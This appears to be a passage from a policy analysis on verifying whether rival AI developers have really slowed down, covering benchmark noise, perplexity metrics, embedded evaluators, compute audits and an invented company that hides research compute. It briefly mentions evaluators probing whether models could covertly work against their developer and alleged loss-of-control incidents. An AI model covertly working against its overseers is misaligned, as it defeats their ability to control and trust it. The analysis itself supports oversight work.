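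To calculate how long the observer has to wait, suppose that these effects typically move each score two points away from the company's underlying trend. This is a judgement, and probably not a pessimistic one for a company that releases a major model every few months. The change between two scores then has a typical error of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points. The expected shortfall after m months is:

shortfall = (r − s) × m / 12

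r is the old rate in points a year and s is the new one.

After six months, a company at half speed is expected to score 3.75 points below the old trend. If its score matches that shortfall, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4, assuming normally distributed errors, and the estimated probability that the company has slowed rises from an initial 25% to 45%. After nine months, the expected shortfall is 5.6 points. A score that far below the trend gives a ratio of about 7 and raises the initial 25% to 71%, just above the two-thirds that the developer in the earlier example needed.

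The rival's score may not fall exactly on the expected line, so it takes longer to judge with confidence whether the rival has slowed. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of calling a full-speed rival slow and wants a 90% chance of recognising one that has slowed, the expected shortfall has to reach 8.3 points.

| Cut in the rate of progress | Shortfall after six months | Time needed for a confident verdict |
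|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.9 points | 26 months |
| Half | 3.75 points | 13 months |
| Complete stop | 7.5 points | 7 months |

It takes more than a year of scores to establish that a rival has halved its pace. A single six-week delay will never show up in the scores, because it shifts them by at most 1.7 points and the difference doesn't grow over time.

The calculation also uses 15 points a year as the company's pace without restraint. If AI has raised that pace to 25 points, a company that holds itself to 15 will look as if it hasn't slowed down.

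### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a different measure of capability, based on how well a model predicts data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants companies to compare their models on this measure, and he published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

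A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Testers run it through a text it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these are p₁ to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lambert explains in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A lower value means better predictions. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

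OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities in this table assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
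| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model given open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | New mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Not known |

Perplexity is harder to saturate than an ordinary benchmark. A benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly all its questions, whereas models can keep getting better at predicting a text until only its real randomness remains. Nobody knows where that limit is. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's warning that progress will seem to slow as models approach the limit, although each small gain will then mean a larger leap in intelligence. An observer could mistake these smaller gains for a slowdown.

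Perplexity also reflects algorithmic progress. Thezvi quotes a METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and isn't sure perplexity is the right basis for pacing, but considers it much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki adds that the measure works regardless of how much of the research AI has done.

Perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, which can be large. Thezvi reads the published graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. OpenAI was competing hard throughout those years, and its models improved enormously, mostly because of post-training and the move to reasoning models. A rival that judged by perplexity would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress.

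The figures for 2026 are more informative because they show fast progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's curve accelerated steeply that year, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. OpenAI was calling for a slowdown when it published this, so it had little reason to exaggerate its speed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Another commentator, thezvi, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

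### Comparing perplexity between companies

Log-perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose one company's model has a total loss (the sum of the −ln p terms) of 800 on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a log-perplexity of 0.80. If a second company's model predicts the text equally well but splits it into 1,250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.64, which is beyond the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are.

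Testers can solve this by dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model. If the text in the example has 4,000 bytes, both models score 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested reporting this number. Microsoft's models use OpenAI's tokens, so Microsoft tested MAI-2 Base on the same code with OpenAI's permission. It published a log-perplexity of 0.819, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

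Choosing the text to test models on is harder. OpenAI can't give its internal code to every competitor, and a competitor that had the code could train on it. Code may also be a poor guide to other abilities. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* tests models on 546 kinds of English text and code because a good result on one may not carry over to the rest. A shared measure would need a similar range of texts, and someone other than the companies would have to keep them secret.

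Thezvi argues that the most important figure at first is the change in perplexity between models of the same family. Each company can measure this with its own text and tokens, and that is enough for a rival to judge its pace. He wants Anthropic and Google to publish these figures for a series of models. Anthropic's silence is hard to interpret because it had just sold shares to the public, and securities law restricted what it could say until 14 December.

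### Agreements to stop at a threshold

Some proposals would have companies stop when their models reach a given level of capability, instead of limiting what they put into research. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or designing biological weapons. If a model failed the tests, its developer would pause the training and release of that model and similar ones, and notify the other developers, who would also pause. They would all resume only after researchers had analysed the danger and put adequate precautions in place.

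The pause could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction, or companies could agree to it by contract. It could also rely on one auditor that tests every company's models, or on a law. Alaga and Schuett saw competition law as a major obstacle because rivals would be agreeing to hold back products. They thought a shared auditor might avoid part of this problem by passing on the warnings.

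Alaga and Schuett didn't define how dangerous a capability had to be, what counted as a similar model or which research was related, which makes it much harder for a company to tell whether its rivals have complied. Under their scheme, developers would stop publishing related research, but Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should stop doing the research. They also mentioned advice that companies plan other uses for the chips that a pause leaves idle. A company could therefore follow the scheme and still accumulate a large software overhang.

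Pachocki's proposal leaves similar gaps. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current methods of checking a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he named neither a first limit nor a date. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would verify the milestone.

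In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a company could easily make its model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. If the test consisted of code, for example, the company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its results on a known dataset. A broad set of secret texts would make such sabotage harder. Both agree that limiting pretraining alone is not enough, because post-training would remain unrestricted.

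Stein-Perlman also objects that under any limit on finished models, a software overhang still builds up, and the pause will probably end suddenly if another country steals the new methods. He would rather cap research compute or delay the use of new models.

Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Under the last of his five principles for legislation, regulators could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities exceed the thresholds, unless its safeguards have improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

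His preference makes sense if methods keep improving, because regulators would have to keep lowering a compute cap, whereas a capability threshold can stay where it is. A threshold also lets companies use as much compute as they like on models that are safe enough.

A threshold is of limited use to a rival because it concerns the level a company has reached, not how fast it is moving. A company well below the threshold can race towards it and comply fully. One that reaches it may stop, or may improve its safeguards and continue at full speed. If the regulator allowed a model, competitors would learn only that it was either below the threshold or well enough protected.

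thezvi questions whether mandatory tests would have any force, since the major companies already test their models before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, not just slow its arrival. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That margin would be even harder to measure, because testers struggle to write and grade problems that no person can solve.

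The AI Futures Project gives capability scores a smaller role. If scores rose faster than intended, the government would adjust the shares of compute that companies must reserve for customers and safety research. This would correct for algorithmic progress not covered by the compute rules. The government could use an index such as the ECI, preferably with more weight on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. But if it takes 13 months of public scores to recognise that the pace has halved, the adjustments would come much too late.

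### Testing unreleased models on fixed dates

The adjustments could come sooner if evaluators tested each company's best internal model on the same day every month, whether or not the company planned to release it. The tests would include checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Release decisions would then not affect the results, and companies couldn't choose a convenient time for the test.

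Regular tests also produce more data. If monthly scores typically differed from the trend by two points, as assumed for public scores, and the errors were independent, an observer could detect that the pace had halved in about ten months instead of 13, with the same confidence. If the tests reduced the typical error to one point, detection would take about six months. These estimates are optimistic, because internal models also improve in steps and a flaw in the benchmarks would affect every reading.

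The evaluators would have to fix the test conditions in advance, with the same harness, time limits and number of attempts for each model. They would report scores both with and without cheating. When they introduced a new benchmark, they would run it on older checkpoints too, so that old and new models could still be compared. The company would have to keep those checkpoints and declare every model it was training, since the results could not show that it had slowed down if it was hiding a model.

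Perplexity suits such a timetable well because it falls fairly smoothly during a pretraining run, and testers can measure it before the model has learned to follow instructions. To measure the effects of RL, they would need to test later checkpoints on practical work, such as long programming tasks. If perplexity stopped improving while scores on the practical tasks kept rising, the company would have moved its effort from pretraining to post-training, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.

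During a pause in large training runs, monthly tests would show whether the company was still improving its existing models with more reinforcement learning. They would also reveal a jump in capability soon after training resumed, rather than months later when a model was released. A company that didn't want competitors to know its capability level could publish only the change in its scores since the first test. A rival could compare that change with the company's earlier rate of improvement, and the evaluators could keep the scores confidential.

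## Checking the figures and reading them together

Most of the figures that could change a rival's mind, including monthly tests of unreleased models, job logs and reference runs, require an outsider with inside access. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let in outside evaluators, though on different terms and mostly to examine something other than the pace of development.

### Embedded evaluators

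Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making a pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. In September he promised they would check whether Anthropic kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, METR presumably doesn't have the number of parameters (P), so it can't use the formula 6 × P × D to check a training compute figure. It would have to use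 only the chips and the length of the run.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to see such evidence and publish their conclusions. A rival would then have to rely on an evaluator's conclusions about the figures it most wants to see.

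OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

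| Evaluator | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run, and OpenAI's monitoring |
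| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Of these, only METR's work at Anthropic has produced a published estimate of pace. METR also published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, and the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Apollo Research plans two reports, but its four-month period ends in mid-March 2027 if it began with the agreement.

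None of the four OpenAI assignments is to measure how fast the company is moving. METR can sample checkpoints from the largest RL run, so it will probably learn when that run took place, but its task is to find misbehaviour. If these evaluators report no problems, a rival learns almost nothing about OpenAI's pace.

They may not hear about it informally either. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. METR's evidence at Anthropic included informal Slack polls. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

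Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the result. The same approach would suit claims about pacing. A company might claim that it had started no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP between two dates, and the evaluator would publish whether that was true, false or impossible to check. The published result would reveal no methods and need few redactions.

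GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least once a quarter. Quarterly reports are too slow to catch a company that moves its chips back to research, but a rival could use them to judge whether to trust the company's own more frequent figures.

### Who checks the checker

An evaluator forms its own view of a company, while an auditor only confirms a figure the company has published. Both can have reasons to please the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

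Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but as a business partner it still has reasons to stay on good terms.

CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. According to InfoCom, Amodei's proposed legislation would require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. If an agency also licensed compute auditors and assigned them to companies, a company couldn't choose a lenient one.

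### Penalties for a false figure

Larsen and Dean recommend that companies publish their compute reports through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety framework that a California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish. As soon as possible, they want the reports moved into financial filings or put under a regulation with penalties large enough to deter violations.

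SB 53 forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own framework. A false compute figure in a blog post might fall outside that rule, but if the company's framework committed it to reporting the figure, a false one would misstate its compliance. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026.

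Securities law carries larger penalties and also applies to the executives who sign a filing. It is stricter about the past than the future, because US law protects many forecasts that come with suitable warnings. Lying about how much computing power a company used for capabilities research last quarter, such as by claiming it was 20%, is therefore riskier than lying about how much it intends to use. A general promise of caution carries even less legal risk, especially for Anthropic after the warnings it gave investors before its listing. It repeatedly told them that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report.

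Securities law probably deters a false claim of slowing down less than it deters a false revenue figure, because investors mostly sue when they lose money. A company that made such a claim would have better models than investors expected, and its shares might fall only if the deception came out.

Governments can also sue developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can reveal internal records, though usually long after a rival has had to decide what to do.

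Larsen and Dean accept that executives might still lie, that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge, and that a company might drift into using outside compute or mislabelling research without anyone intending to deceive. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither. They also expect a chief executive and board who face penalties to check their own figures more carefully, which would at least help prevent unintentional drift.

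### Staff who can report violations

A company that fakes a slowdown needs the silence of everyone who knows. If each of n informed employees independently has a probability p of reporting the deception within a year, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about a deception has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64% when 50 people know and 10% when five do. A lack of reports is therefore modest evidence of honesty if a deception would involve many people (a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for 50), and almost no evidence if it would involve only a handful. Hiding a large cluster takes engineers, buyers and accountants, whereas a few senior researchers could break a waiting period by themselves. The true chance of a report when 50 people know may be lower than 64%, because employees share the same loyalties and fears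 and so don't decide independently.

Whistleblower law affects p. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and an engineer who sees an undeclared training run may not be one of them. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law. Putting a compute report in a legal filing instead of a blog post therefore protects more of the people who could reveal that it is false.

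Evaluators could also question a developer's employees. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on site and question employees, as they do at banks and nuclear power plants. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is weaker, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

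### Checking the work on the chips

A person standing next to a server can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. Technical verification is meant to provide that information without exposing the company's models. The simplest version works roughly as follows.

1. An auditor lists the chips in a data centre.
2. For each job, the company deposits a digital fingerprint of the code, data and results. The fingerprint reveals none of them, but the company can't alter the record later without changing it.
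3. The auditor picks some jobs at random and repeats part of each on a machine it trusts. If the results match the fingerprints, those jobs were what the company declared.
4. Sensors outside the chips measure power and network traffic, to show whether the machines did more work than the company declared.

It is important that checks be unpredictable. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant describes a system in which the company can't predict which network link the verifier will sample, or when. The participant would verify inference first and rely on later audits of models until methods for verifying training are ready.

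Network sensors are best at finding large training runs, because thousands of chips training one model exchange far more data than chips serving customers separately. Small experiments don't stand out this way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also notes that power meters and bandwidth monitors can't show what is being computed.

Confidential computing goes further by using a protected area of the chip to run code that both sides have inspected, on inputs that each side keeps secret, and releasing only the result. This could help with the perplexity problem, because a competitor's model could be tested on OpenAI's internal code without the competitor seeing the code or OpenAI seeing the model. Nvidia's H100 and later Blackwell chips already support this on a limited scale, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it is secure against the most capable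 states.

The board reports that expert estimates for building verification into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher (2025), in a survey of verification methods, calls research on the subject nascent. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, and *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says the field had lacked people who met and agreed on the next steps. The technology won't settle whether a rival slowed down in the winter of 2026.

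Two companies in the same country may not need technology that proves which code ran. Much of the difficulty comes from assuming that a state will tamper with the hardware and that no inspector is acceptable to both sides. American companies can use human auditors, the same courts and ordinary business records. Even if the technology matures, they will still need an auditor to judge whether the code was capabilities research.

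### What rivals may tell each other

Companies can protect trade secrets by publishing ratios, indexes and an evaluator's verdicts instead of raw figures. This works less well when the evidence itself is secret, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival who can't see it has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

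The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement between companies to slow AI development as a restriction of output. If the court found that the agreement had no purpose other than restricting output, it would automatically rule the agreement illegal, and safety reasons would be unlikely to change that ruling. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

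Competitors can get into legal trouble without signing anything. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately sent each other the start dates of their next training runs, a court might take the exchange as evidence that they had agreed on a pace. A public offer to slow down if others do is also risky, because US regulators have treated some such offers as invitations to collude.

Holland & Knight's remedies only partly solve the antitrust problem. Companies can agree to invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own development timeline, which a court would view very differently from a collective promise to slow down. They can also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research ventures some protection. They can involve the government, and Congress could pass an explicit exemption. Amodei also mentions government mediation or antitrust waivers. Embedded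 evaluators avoid most of the problem, since a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone.

The safest disclosure is therefore one that a company makes independently and publicly about what it has already done. A register of planned training runs can meet that standard if the regulator publishes each date only after it has passed.

### Five cross-checks

Figures are harder to fake when they have to agree with records that someone else keeps.

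A company's compute report should match its chip purchases. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s, receives 300,000 and retires 50,000. The remaining 1,250,000 provide 420 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the report covers only 378 million, 125,000 chips are unaccounted for. Some may be waiting for electricity, which an auditor can confirm on a visit. Invoices and leases are better evidence than the company's inventory, because the company would need a supplier's help to falsify them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can also rent data centres in other jurisdictions, so the auditor has to check payments as well as buildings.

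If a company claims to have left chips idle, its electricity use should match the claim. The 100,000-chip site described earlier draws about 138 megawatts at full load. If 30% of its chips were idle, and idle equipment drew 30% of full power, the site would need about 109 megawatts. A reading of 130 megawatts would mean that only about 8% were idle.

Customer revenue can help check a company's claim about how much computing it uses to serve customers. Suppose a company normally earns seven dollars for every dollar it spends on serving paying customers, roughly Anthropic's ratio. If it claimed to have spent $5 billion on serving them but earned only $20 billion, the ratio would have fallen to four. At the old ratio, $20 billion of revenue needs about $2.9 billion of computing, which leaves $2.1 billion to explain. The difference could come from lower prices, models that reason for longer,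 or research labelled as customer service.

Staff transfers can be checked against the job log. If 100 people have moved to safety work, their accounts and any AI agents they had running should stop launching pretraining experiments.

Internal test scores are the slowest check on a claimed research cut. Under the relation used earlier for compute caps, a company that cuts its research compute by two thirds should improve its methods at a little under half the old speed. Its scores may keep rising for months from methods it had already found, and detecting a slowdown that large takes about a year of public scores. If monthly internal scores stayed on the old trend for a year, the claimed cut would be hard to believe.

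### Two developers with the same announcement

Alder and Birch are invented developers that each own the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and use 64% of them for capabilities R&D. On the same day, both announce that they are postponing their next large pretraining run by three months, moving 100 researchers to safety work, and cutting capabilities R&D to 20% of their computing power. They publish identical reports, but only Alder's is true.

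| Chips in use | Both, before | Both, as reported | Alder, actual | Birch, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D on own chips | 320,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 |
| Serving customers | 100,000 | 280,000 | 280,000 | 160,000 |
| Safety, idle and other | 80,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Capabilities R&D on rented chips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total capabilities R&D | 320,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 320,000 |

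Birch has replaced its large run with many small experiments. It labels 120,000 chips' worth of them as customer service and runs others on machines it rents through another firm. Its total research compute hasn't changed, so it loses only the results that need a large run. Alder's research slows by a factor of about 2.3, so it does roughly six weeks' worth in three months.

Most figures that reach the press would be the same for both developers. Both have postponed the run and moved 100 people. Both keep their own chips busy, so their sites draw about the same power. For months, both release models they trained before the announcement. Their public test scores would be too noisy to tell the two apart.

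The differences appear in records that outsiders seldom see. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, Birch pays about $650 million in rent over the three months. If revenue rises in proportion to the number of chips serving customers, Alder's grows 2.8-fold and Birch's only 1.6-fold. Revenue alone isn't conclusive, though, because Alder might lack the customers to fill its new capacity. Birch's transferred researchers may also be launching experiments still.

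A reference run would measure the research itself. If both developers had been making their methods three times as efficient each year, Birch's would become about 32% more efficient over the three months and Alder's about 13%. A difference that small is hard to measure, and Birch could hide it by leaving its new methods out of the run.

An auditor who examined the customer jobs would quickly find the mislabelling. Mislabelled jobs make up 43% of the computing that Birch attributes to customers, so a random sample of ten jobs, weighted by compute, would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Larsen and Dean's published sample covers only non-capabilities research projects, so it would miss these jobs. The auditor would also have to trace customer accounts to real customers.

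The rented machines are harder to find. If the auditor corrected the labels but missed the rentals, Birch would appear to have cut its research compute by 31% and slowed by a factor of 1.3, even though it hadn't cut its research compute at all. If Birch were more careful, it would rent 220,000 chips and use its own chips exactly as it reported. An auditor checking its own data centres would then find nothing wrong, but its payments for computing would be about $1.4 billion higher.

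### From 33% to 80%

In the earlier example, an announcement raised the estimated probability that a rival had slowed from 25% to 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose the rival now publishes an audited compute allocation report that shows a large cut in research. A company that had slowed would publish such a report with probability 0.8, since the audit might be late or incomplete, and a racing company would do so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 2 and the estimate rises to 80%, above the two-thirds that the developer in the example needed.

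The 0.1 assumes that the auditor would find what Birch did. If the audit covered only the company's own data centres, a racing company might pass with probability 0.3. The ratio would then fall to 2.7, and the estimate would reach only 57%. An unaudited report is still weaker evidence, and if a racing company would publish one with probability 0.5, the estimate rises only to 44%.

If the rival could have produced the audited report and didn't, the estimated probability that it has slowed down falls from 33% to 10%. This calculation uses a 0.2 probability that the report would be missing if the rival had slowed down, and 0.9 if it hadn't. It applies only once such audits are available. No developer had published one when Larsen and Dean made their proposal, so a missing report in 2026 is much weaker evidence that the rival hasn't slowed down.

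A second piece of evidence counts only for what it adds to the first:

new odds = old odds × P(second | first, slowed) / P(second | first, racing)

Suppose another auditor confirms the 20% figure from the same job log. This adds little evidence, because a racing company that had already fooled one auditor with a false log would probably fool the next. If the second audit confirms the figure with probability 0.95 at a company that has slowed and 0.9 at one that hasn't, the estimated probability that the company has slowed rises only from 80% to 81%. Treating the second audit as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would instead raise the odds from 4:1 to 32:1, and the estimate to 97%.

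Suppliers' records would add more evidence, because they don't come from the company's log. Suppose the probability that a company that passed the audit has its chips and rental payments fully accounted for is 0.3 if it is still racing and 0.9 if it has slowed. If they are fully accounted for, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the estimated probability that the company has slowed rises to 92%.

News coverage makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Dozens of reports described the measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November, and nearly all of them are based on one essay by Amodei. The earlier prospectus is separate evidence of the delay, but another newspaper article about the essay is not.

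### A minimum set of disclosures

A developer that wanted to convince its rivals would need the following, in order of importance.

1. An audited report of all its research compute, as a share and as an index of the total amount. It should include rented machines and paid use of other companies' models, and an auditor should reconcile it with suppliers' invoices. This would expose both of Birch's methods.

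2. Reference runs at fixed dates, with an auditor free to search recent experiments for methods the company left out. Research compute can't show how much each experiment yields, so this is the best available check on algorithmic progress.

3. A register of large pretraining and RL runs, with planned dates, actual dates and sizes, as the baseline for any delay.

4. Monthly test scores for the best internal model, which would eventually reveal faster progress that the other figures had missed.

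5. Monthly counts of capabilities researchers, the work of AI agents and the date on which each new model entered research use. These help to explain a change in the other figures but are weak by themselves.

In the example, the first item could get a rival above two-thirds. Without it, the other items would need to be unusually complete to do so. Release dates, the compute used in the largest run and one-off announcements of staff transfers can be left out, because Birch could match Alder on all of them.

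Some discoveries should reverse a verdict that the company has slowed. They include unexplained chips or rental payments, an undeclared large run, a refusal to let the auditor see contracts, and a change in the definition of capabilities research without recalculating earlier figures. A sudden jump in internal scores or a credible report from an employee should at least reopen the question. Suppose the company can't explain some rental payments. The probability of this might be 0.05 at a company that had slowed, because of bad bookkeeping, and 0.5 at one that was still racing. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, which lowers the estimated probability that the company has slowed from 80% to 29%.

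A verdict also goes out of date. If a company that had slowed has a 5% chance each month of going back to full speed, an 80% estimate that it is still slowed falls to 65% after four months without a new report. That is below two-thirds, so the developer in the example should no longer rely on it.
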